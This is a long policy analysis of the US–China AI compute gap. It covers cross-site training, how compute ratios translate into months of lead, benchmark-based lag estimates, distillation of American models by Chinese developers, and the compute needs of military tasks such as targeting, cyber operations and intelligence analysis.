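A full set of adjustments to a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, is 16 trillion bits of data. One of the 400-gigabit-per-second links in the November roadmap would take 40 seconds to carry it. Developers can use many links at once. They can also compress the data or let sites work independently for longer between exchanges, but either can make training less effective.

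Liu Yunjie, the chief scientist of Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, thinks better networks can overcome the scattering of China's computing resources. In an October 2026 article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, he proposed integrating them into "one immense supercomputer". He cited Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at one site. Liu's laboratory develops such networks, so he has an interest in the result, and the tests show only that the method works at the scale tested. He also warned that traditional networks lose half their transmission efficiency when more than 0.5% of data packets are lost.

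Different chips would remain incompatible even with a perfect network. China's stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips and products from about a dozen Chinese makers, each with its own software. CAICT considers the difficulty of combining different chips a major obstacle to more flexible use of AI compute, Global Times reports. More than ten Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to a new model from the developer SenseTime on the day of its release, but that involved running a finished model on each chip separately, which is much easier than training one model across all of them.

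A national project would do better to use a single type of chip, and Huawei's Ascends are the obvious choice. China had perhaps 1.4 million H100-equivalents of them by the end of October, including ten months of the output Epoch expects for 2026. A project that used all of them would have just over a quarter of OpenAI's compute. Half of the Ascends due in 2026 also have slower memory, which makes them better suited to inference than to training. The chips most useful for training are often abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

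Building large new clusters is more practical than linking old ones. In July 2026 the state-backed company Sugon announced a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators. The chipmaker Moore Threads and JD Cloud are planning another of the same size, which will also be open to companies across industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*. Both clusters match CSIS's example in number of chips but not in computing power. The Moore Threads chips that ChinaTalk counted averaged 0.15 of an H100 each, so 100,000 of them would equal 15,000 H100s. Newer Moore Threads chips may be faster, but even if they matched the average for Huawei's chips, the cluster would equal only 56,000 H100s.

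### The United States could concentrate too

If both countries pooled two-thirds of their compute, the ratio between the two projects would be seven to one again. Concentration helps China only to the extent that it pools a larger share of its compute than the United States does.

American companies are already concentrating compute without a government plan. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrated how this share could grow: if the two companies started at 20% and grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would reach about 80% within five years. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese start-ups can't bid for capacity on this scale. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic,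 according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

Google could move even faster. It had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, of which its laboratory, DeepMind, used 1.6 million. Google could have more than doubled DeepMind's compute without buying more chips, though its cloud customers and other products would have had less. In an emergency, the US government could try to combine several companies' capacity. OpenAI and DeepMind together had more compute than all of China at the end of 2025.

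The United States would need to notice a Chinese project in time to respond. CSIS suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, and that Washington might learn of a major advance one or two years late. One cluster might stay hidden that long, but the transfer of two-thirds of the country's compute would be much harder to hide because so many companies would lose access to chips they were using.

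### Was China pooling its compute by late 2026?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts concentrating its compute in 2026. By the end of November, there was no public evidence that it had begun to do this for a single national AI project. The computing network was still mostly a catalogue, and the largest new clusters were intended for many users. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Zhipu had delayed its model releases because it lacked advanced chips. Nobody, then, seems to have been redirecting enough compute to one of China's strongest developers.

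Beijing's priorities may explain this just as well as technical difficulty does. RAND describes Chinese policy as focused on economic and industrial uses of AI, which are better served by spreading compute among many users than by one enormous training project. That could change if Chinese leaders came to believe a single model would decide the contest.

A smaller secret project is possible. ChinaTalk assumes that only about 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment, so a project could take a tenth of the country's compute without much visible disruption. That would give the project about 460,000 H100-equivalents, a twelfth of OpenAI's likely total.

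## How many months of AI progress does a compute advantage buy?

A developer with five times its rival's compute should be about seven and a half months ahead if both have equally good algorithms and the rival can't train on its models. Copying from American models probably cuts that lead to around four months. The actual lead in late 2026 was about six or seven months by most measures, because the leading American laboratories had far more than five times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones.

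### From a ratio to a delay

Each doubling of training compute makes a model somewhat better, by roughly the same amount each time. Capability therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, and each further improvement of the same size takes more compute than the last. A better algorithm that gets the same result from half the compute has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Effective compute measures both contributions together, as compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

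Suppose a leading developer's compute quadruples in a year, as forecasts implied for OpenAI in 2026, while its algorithms become 3.2 times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows about 13-fold. A rival with the same algorithms and a thirteenth of the compute has as much effective compute today as the leader had a year ago, so it is a year behind. The general formula is:

Lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ g

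Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the yearly growth rate of effective compute, which is ln(13), or about 2.56, in this example. A five-to-one ratio gives a lag of 1.61 ÷ 2.56 = 0.63 years, or seven and a half months.

Each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months to the lag at this growth rate, so an American laboratory that gave up half its compute would lose only that much of its lead. The lag stays constant as long as the ratio does. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, a five-to-one ratio would mean a 14-month lag, although each month would bring less progress.

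### The sixteen-to-one estimate

Working backwards from the Institute for Progress's October 2026 analysis gives the 13-fold growth rate. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. It then used the past relationship between compute and capability to convert that advantage into a lead of about 13 months.

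The figure is higher than the seven-to-one ratio between national totals partly because American compute is more concentrated in the companies that train the best models.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses a rougher rule that ten times the compute is worth one to two years of AI progress. He doesn't derive it. The table uses both rules to convert several compute ratios into months.

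| Compute ratio | Institute for Progress's rate | Alexander, if ten to one is worth one year | Alexander, if ten to one is worth two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 | 8 | 17 |
| 7 to 1 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 to 1 | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 | 14 | 29 |

The Institute's rate nearly matches the fast end of Alexander's range. It deserves more weight because it comes from data, but the slow end, which corresponds to effective compute growing only about threefold a year, isn't absurd. All of these figures are for two developers, so the five-to-one row applies to the two countries only if the compute of their leading projects also differs by five to one.

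### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Institute compared its prediction with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

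The estimated lag depends heavily on which models are compared. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 in July 2025, beating a Google model released four months earlier, which scored 144.0. But OpenAI's o3, released three weeks after Google's model, scored 146.8, and DeepSeek's V3.2 still fell short of that in December with 144.6. Each score is also uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3 is 141.9 to 148.4, a spread equal to about five months of progress at the recent American pace of 15 points a year.

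Governments have made their own comparisons. NDTV reports on a study by the UK's AI Security Institute of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2026. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes their finding on the model's ability to carry out cyber operations.

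| Source of estimate | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, most of 2025 | Leading open-weight models and the closed frontier | 6 to 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the closed frontier | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 on average |
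| US and UK governments, 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, in cyber tasks | About 6 |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Chinese and American models on the ECI | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The shortest estimate in the table, Epoch AI's four months, is closer to the others than it looks. Epoch AI also gives the gap as 8 points on the index, which would take more than six months to gain at 15 points a year. The two methods give different answers because American scores rise in jumps.

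Rankings exaggerate these jumps. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated Kimi K3 as proof that the American advantage was gone. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because four American companies had released new models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations showed China behind throughout the year, while people kept describing it as about to catch up.

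By late November the gap may have been widening. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis gave 65 points to the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 to the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of that difference comes from tests Artificial Analysis had just added, on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware also cites a forecast that the lag could reach nine months if American companies stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

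### What the tests miss

Most of these estimates use release dates, which probably make the American lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. OpenAI, for instance, announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. DeepSeek still hadn't matched it by December 2025, almost a year after the announcement, though OpenAI may have improved the model before releasing it. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this difference in release timing.

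Chinese models may also do better on tests than in use. Epoch AI warns that models trained on other models' outputs can be tuned to particular benchmarks and often do worse at recalling knowledge.

Votes by ordinary users show less of the difference. On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model had 1,464, according to Heffernan. Reports call this a gap of 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If the scores work like chess ratings, a 39-point difference means that users prefer the American model 56% of the time. Epoch AI notes that people also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a much smaller and cheaper model, about 56% of the time. Users can probably barely tell the two countries' best models apart, as SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* says, but votes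 on easy questions don't show which model can complete a week of difficult engineering.

Other measurement problems make China look further behind than it is. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary, so comparisons that cover only open-weight models may miss the strongest Chinese ones. Comparisons made just after a big American release also measure the gap at its widest.

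The lag varies by task as well. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. A month or two later, Kimi K3 was still half a year behind in cyber operations. An average over dozens of tests doesn't show how far behind China is at any one task, and the task that matters to a military may be one that no public benchmark covers.

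### What distillation contributes

Compute alone predicts that Chinese developers would lag US developers by 13 months, but the index shows a lag of 6.5 months. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation explains the difference.

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

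Distillation has become more valuable as training methods have changed. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes, which takes a lot of compute because most attempts teach it little. A developer that distils the finished model gets the successful solutions without having to run the failed attempts.

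American companies say Chinese developers do this on a huge scale without permission. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats it as a campaign against American AI. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million. The Chinese government rejects the accusations, and several of the laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

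In the formula, 6.5 months equals a fourfold increase in compute, because cutting a sixteen-to-one ratio to four to one halves the number of months it is worth. When 80,000 Hours says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, it is restating the Institute's estimate in another unit, not providing independent evidence for it.

The independent evidence is thin. The Institute calibrated its estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones. Epoch AI looked at the same experiments and found that distillation reduced training compute several-fold on one science test but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. It also considered Olmo 3, an open model that was trained using distillation, among other methods, and needed a sixth as much data as comparable models. From these cases, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation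 yields several-fold savings across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. A factor of four is consistent with that conclusion, but so is a factor of three or seven.

The 6.5 months is also the difference between a predicted lag and a measured one, so an error in either would change it. If the true ratio between laboratories were ten to one, compute would predict a lag of 11 months and leave only about four to explain. Adding two months to the measured lag for unreleased American models would instead raise the unexplained part to 8.5 months. These uncertainties are a good reason to follow the advice in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), which urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

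Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can bring a quick jump in an area where a developer has no training process of its own, but helps much less elsewhere. A developer still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings. The benefit also depends on the size of the model being trained. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, that model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

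At a ratio of five to one, the estimated lag depends on how distillation helps the follower. If it always multiplies the follower's compute by four, the remaining ratio is 1.25 to one and the lag is only a month. If it halves the lag, the lag is just under four months. The second estimate is more plausible because a follower has to wait for the American model to come out, collect its answers and then train, and Epoch AI assumes that a training run takes about three months. The AI Futures Project also expected a lag of three to six months at five to one.

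### Can American companies stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of systematic extraction. In 2026 they also moved to close an exploit that had let Chinese companies see the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says its new measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and it expects them to cost 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

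Even a 99% cut in messages may leave enough for distillation. According to Epoch, developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic's February disclosure attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which implies perhaps 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that rate, 1% of the 180 million messages Anthropic counted later would still contain about 14 billion tokens. However, each token is less useful for distillation without the model's reasoning.

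Developers can also work around the missing reasoning. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. In China, grey-market "transfer stations" resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some offer their users' conversations as training data.

Coding is especially hard to protect. When Claude works on a program, the customer's own computer carries out its commands to edit files and run tests, so the customer can see them. A Chinese developer can train on those commands without the hidden reasoning, and can check the resulting code by running it. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where Chinese developers have copied the most and come closest to the frontier. It is also the most useful skill for AI research and cyberattacks.

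### Ideas, talent and efficient designs

ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because distillation is only one advantage of coming second. Specialised datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning get cheaper within months of their first sale. Followers can also learn promising methods when researchers publish them, talk about them at parties or take them to a new employer, and spies may steal methods that don't spread in these ways.

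Knowing what works can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. A follower that knew exactly which experiments had succeeded could, in principle, avoid spending most of the other $4.5 billion. But MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't skip most of the experiments.

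The formula already allows for much of this, because it assumes both sides have equally good algorithms at any given moment, which is true only if ideas spread almost immediately. If Chinese developers instead got each American improvement six months late, and algorithms became 3.2 times as efficient each year, their lag would grow by nearly three months. Published and leaked methods keep the lag from being longer than the formula predicts, but they do little to explain why it is shorter.

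China has plenty of talented researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's leading AI researchers studied there as undergraduates, and that more of them now stay to work. SAN cites a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. But American laboratories still pay much better. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American salary is around double even after adjusting for living costs. Good researchers also need compute to test their ideas. For both reasons, Epoch thinks laboratories with more compute probably discover improvements faster.

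Chinese developers have nonetheless invented important ways to use less compute. Many involve attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others in a text. The compute this takes rises steeply as the text gets longer. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces it by ignoring most of the possible connections between words, and Moonshot's hybrid linear attention can handle texts of up to a million tokens with far less compute and memory, according to Chan. Both companies published their methods, so American developers can use them too, and efficiency gains that both countries share equally don't change the ratio.

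Are Chinese models more efficient than American ones? Alexander says they aren't, and attributes most claims to the contrary to mistakes in counting chips. Epoch AI's data give a more mixed picture:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
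| Qwen3 reasoning model (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |

Qwen3 scored almost six points more than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the same amount of compute. It was less than five points behind GPT-5, which took perhaps 14 times as much. Better engineering, distillation, or tuning for the tests may explain this, but we can't tell which from the scores. Epoch estimates that xAI used about a hundred times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3, and Grok 4 scored only two points higher. The logarithmic rule describes the frontier over several years, but individual models can be far off it, so a comparison of any two models is weak evidence.

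### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a Chinese developer getting strong results from less compute. After its release in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors thought the model showed that advanced AI didn't need so many chips.

The widely quoted $6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of one training run for V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, though the company as a whole spent far more. DeepSeek disclosed 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which works out to about $2 per chip-hour, a plausible rental price.

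Training compute is a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth as much as o1, the OpenAI model that introduced this kind of reasoning, although its figure for o1 is a guess. The formula predicts a lag of 11 months at ten to one, but DeepSeek needed only a few. OpenAI had just shown that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason, a discovery that brought much larger gains than most. DeepSeek worked out how to do this without OpenAI's unpublished details, but it knew that it was possible.

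DeepSeek then fell further behind. Its score on the index rose from 139 in January 2025 to 145 in December. Over roughly the same period, American scores rose from 141, for a small OpenAI model released days after R1, to 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Heim had predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would probably match American models in 2025. On this measure, China ended the year about nine points behind.

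Some of the most prominent people in Chinese AI worry that following has become a habit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites two explanations from the press, that he feared the White House's anger and that he thinks distillation can keep narrowing the gap but will hardly ever let ByteDance take the lead. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening. Chinese executives who want more chips have some reason to sound gloomy, but Zhang's ban deprives ByteDance of a way to narrow the gap, so his doubts are probably sincere.

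### Could the lead reach one or two years?

Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stops chip smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment, and helps American companies prevent distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in all of these measures, so its forecast needs checking against other evidence.

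At the Institute for Progress's rate, a 12-month lead without distillation requires a compute ratio of 13 to one between the leading developers. Anthropic cites a study that puts the national ratio at about 11 to one if the controls get stricter, which would give a lead of 11 months. The ratio between the leading developers is already higher, at 16 to one. If it grew in proportion to the national ratio, it would reach 34 to one as the national ratio rose from 7 to 15, and the lead would be 16 or 17 months. If distillation still reduced the effective ratio by a factor of four, the lead would be ten months.

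The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if nearly everything it asks for works. A 24-month lead, however, would require a compute ratio of about 167 to one, or much slower growth in effective compute, in which case two years would contain less progress than they do now. Anthropic's argument relies instead on developers with more compute using AI to speed up their research and so pull further ahead. The lags measured up to late 2026 do not confirm that this has begun to widen the gap between the two countries.

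## Which military tasks depend on large amounts of compute?

Few military tasks need a noticeable share of a country's AI chips. Drones and missiles steer themselves with small chips on board, and software for targeting and planning needs hundreds or thousands of large ones. A fivefold advantage in compute helps most in cyber operations, intelligence analysis and weapons research, which can nearly always use more chips. Even for these tasks, armed forces can use only the chips connected to their own secure networks, a tiny part of the national total.

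| Task | Where the calculation runs | What five times the compute buys |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding drones and missiles | A small chip in the weapon | Almost nothing directly |
| Targeting, logistics and command support | Servers at headquarters, on ships or in a classified cloud | More users and longer reasoning, until demand is met |
| Intelligence analysis | Data centres | More material examined |
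| Cyber operations | Mostly data centres | More attempts at once |
| Simulation and weapons research | Supercomputers and data centres | More designs tested, in finer detail |
| Training general-purpose models | The largest data centres | Better models for all the other tasks |

### Small chips on board

A drone that recognises a vehicle and steers towards it has to do the calculation itself, because the enemy may jam its radio link. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters for this work, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. The models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a widely available chip with roughly one-fourteenth the computing power of an H200. A million drones would carry the equivalent of about 71,000 H100s, but equipping them would not reduce the national totals, which count data-centre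 chips.

Training these models also takes little compute. Suppose a developer shows an image-recognition model a million pictures a hundred times each, and each showing takes 3 × 10^10 FLOP. The total is 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 running at a third of its full speed would finish in two and a half hours.

Good images for training a model to recognize military targets are harder to get than the compute to train it. Gupta and Reddie describe *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Having five times as many chips would not have sped up the collection of those images.

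Large models don't fit on small platforms. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each fill the memory of nine H100s. Experts at a Chinese army academy have ruled it out for small autonomous vehicles for this reason, according to Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. (The same experts recommend DeepSeek's V3 as more compact, which is odd, because the two models are the same size.)

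Data-centre compute can still help a drone indirectly. A developer can distil a large model into a small one, or train the small one in millions of simulated flights. But the small model has to fit on the drone's chip, and very small models lose much of the large model's ability.

Ships and field headquarters have room for more computing hardware. Anduril and Armada, two American companies, sell portable computing systems for places with poor connections, according to The Washington Times (2026). Such a system could run a fairly large model on site, and the system's size would depend as much on the generator and cooling as on the supply of chips.

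### Targeting, logistics and command

The best public figure for AI use in a war comes from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for targeting and battlefield awareness. American forces used it to identify, prioritise and strike targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank, says daily use rose by 4,425% during the first 38 days and peaked at 20 billion tokens, which implies a starting level of about 440 million tokens a day.

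Processing 20 billion tokens a day would take about 460 H100s, assuming the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the chips run at 10% of full speed, which allows for time spent waiting for memory. A model performs roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses, so this one needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 4 × 10^21 for the day. At 10% of full speed, each H100 performs 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP a day. The load would occupy about one in 70,000 of the H100-equivalents in the United States, or one in 10,000 of China's.

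This estimate could be several times too low, because demand comes in bursts and a model ten times the size would need 4,600 chips. Neither correction raises the total anywhere near the level at which a national compute ratio of five or seven to one would matter.

Extra compute in a headquarters can serve more staff, run a larger model or let the model reason for longer before it answers. But when a commander has one minute to decide, more chips mostly allow more copies of the model to work on the question in parallel, and a single chain of reasoning can't get much longer. An article in Foreign Policy (2026) warns that general-purpose models fail in unfamiliar ways and are vulnerable to manipulation. Because the copies share the same faults, false data that fools one will probably fool the others.

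Much logistics work needs even less compute. Forecasting which engine will fail or routing fuel between bases often requires only ordinary statistical methods and servers. A language model may help staff use the results, at a cost similar to that of other office software.

### Cyber operations, intelligence and research

Compute is more likely to decide the outcome when a problem is hard to solve but its solutions are easy to check. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give code-breaking, shaped explosive charges and the detection of undersea vehicles as examples. They estimate that each promising new code-breaking idea from a team of six mathematicians costs about a million dollars. An AI system could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars.

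At $300 per thousand, an AI idea costs 30 cents, so it would be as good a bet as the mathematicians' idea even if it were three million times less likely to work. The authors therefore expect advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on abundant compute. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority.

If each attempt has the same small, independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of successes. A side with five times the compute can make five times as many attempts, which raises that chance to 1 − e^(−5x).

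| Difficulty (illustrative) | Expected successes, smaller side | Chance for smaller side | Chance for larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.01 | 1% | 5% |
| Middling | 0.4 | 33% | 86% |
| Easy | 3 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

A five-to-one compute advantage helps most on problems of moderate difficulty, where the benefit is large. It also saves time, because the smaller side needs five times as long on average to find the same solution. These estimates assume that attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, so the true benefit of more attempts is probably smaller.

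Searching for flaws in software fits this pattern fairly well, because an attacker can test exploits on a copy of the target. But a better model may raise the chance that each attempt succeeds by far more than a factor of five, and it may find flaws that a weaker one would miss in a million tries. China's lag in model capability could therefore hurt it more in cyber operations than its shortage of chips.

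Password-cracking depends purely on the amount of compute, but a fivefold advantage makes little difference. Each extra random character multiplies the number of possible passwords by 95, the number of characters on an ordinary keyboard. So five times the compute lets an attacker crack passwords only about a third of a character longer in the same time.

In intelligence analysis, extra compute lets an agency examine more of what it collects. Video is especially demanding. Suppose a large model processes one frame a second from each camera, at 250 tokens a frame. Each camera then requires 22 million tokens a day, so the chips that handled Maven's peak could process video from about 900 cameras. Agencies will use small models to discard empty frames first, but an agency with five times the compute can still run the large model on five times as many of the remaining frames.

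The enemy can reduce the value of all this by hiding or planting false signals. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that American forces use AI for deception, along with mass, decentralised command and resilience against cyberattack.

Weapons designers have used large computers for simulation since the first nuclear weapons. More compute allows engineers to test more missile shapes or model the airflow around a missile in finer detail. H100-equivalents are a poor measure here because they are based on 8-bit arithmetic, while traditional physics simulations mostly need 64-bit. New methods can also speed up simulation by more than any plausible difference in hardware. Generous and colleagues cite FourCastNet, a weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulation. Such models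 must first be trained on a large body of existing data, and engineers can't safely trust them far outside it.

### What would 1% of China's compute cover?

Chinese users had 4.6 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026, and one per cent of that is 46,000. This table lists several tasks and compares the number each one needs with 46,000. It uses the assumptions above for inference and assumes that training runs at a third of full speed.

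| Task | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's peak of 20 billion tokens a day | 460 | 1% |
| Training a model like DeepSeek R1 in a month | 4,600 | 10% |
| Training a model like GPT-5 in three months | 25,000 | 55% |
| Watching a million cameras with a large model | 500,000 | 11 times |
| Matching OpenAI's likely compute for research and training | 2.8 million | 61 times |

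The 46,000 chips could process about 2 trillion tokens a day, or a million for each of the roughly two million people in China's armed forces. They could instead run 230,000 AI agents, each handling 100 tokens a second. That capacity would cover planning, translation, logistics and targeting for the whole force and leave plenty for cyber operations and engineering.

They wouldn't cover mass video analysis or the experiments a leading laboratory runs to learn how to train its next model. The GPT-5 row is also generous, because it uses a speculative estimate of the final run alone. The armed forces would have to rely on civilian developers for better general-purpose models.

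One per cent of American compute is about 320,000 H100-equivalents, seven times as much as the same share of Chinese compute. Most of the difference would be useless for the tasks in the first row but very useful for those in the fourth. China could match the American number by giving its armed forces 7% of its compute, which would leave less for its companies. About a fifth of the Chinese total is in chips rented abroad, so the government would have less to draw on in wartime.

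### What Chinese tenders show

Requests to suppliers from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are the best public evidence of how much compute they currently want. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to detect American ships and submarines.

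Chinese military requests for computing power are small. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a military laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 for work on radar and infrared signatures, using mid-sized DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, which equals about eighteen 64-core processors running for a year if those are ordinary processor cores.

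Universities with military ties buy on the same scale. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. An institute there also rented at least 24 older Nvidia A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026.

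Some purchases are larger. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) analyses more than 3,800 records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a particular chip. In the biggest contract, the National University of Defense Technology bought a cluster of 474 servers for 396 million yuan. At the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid, that money would buy about 900 H200s, or 2% of the 46,000 in the example. A logistics force also agreed to spend 20 million yuan on rented chip time. Reuters found a supplier offering H800s at 10 yuan an hour, a rate at which the contract would cover about 230 chips for a year.

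These records suggest that the PLA's open demand is for hundreds or thousands of chips, far below 1% of China's stock. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in saying so, told The Wire China for *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare".

But the records can't establish an upper limit on military use. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems. They think the PLA publishes these tenders partly to attract companies outside the traditional arms industry, so the sample leans towards small, experimental projects. A secret cluster of 46,000 chips would probably not appear in it.

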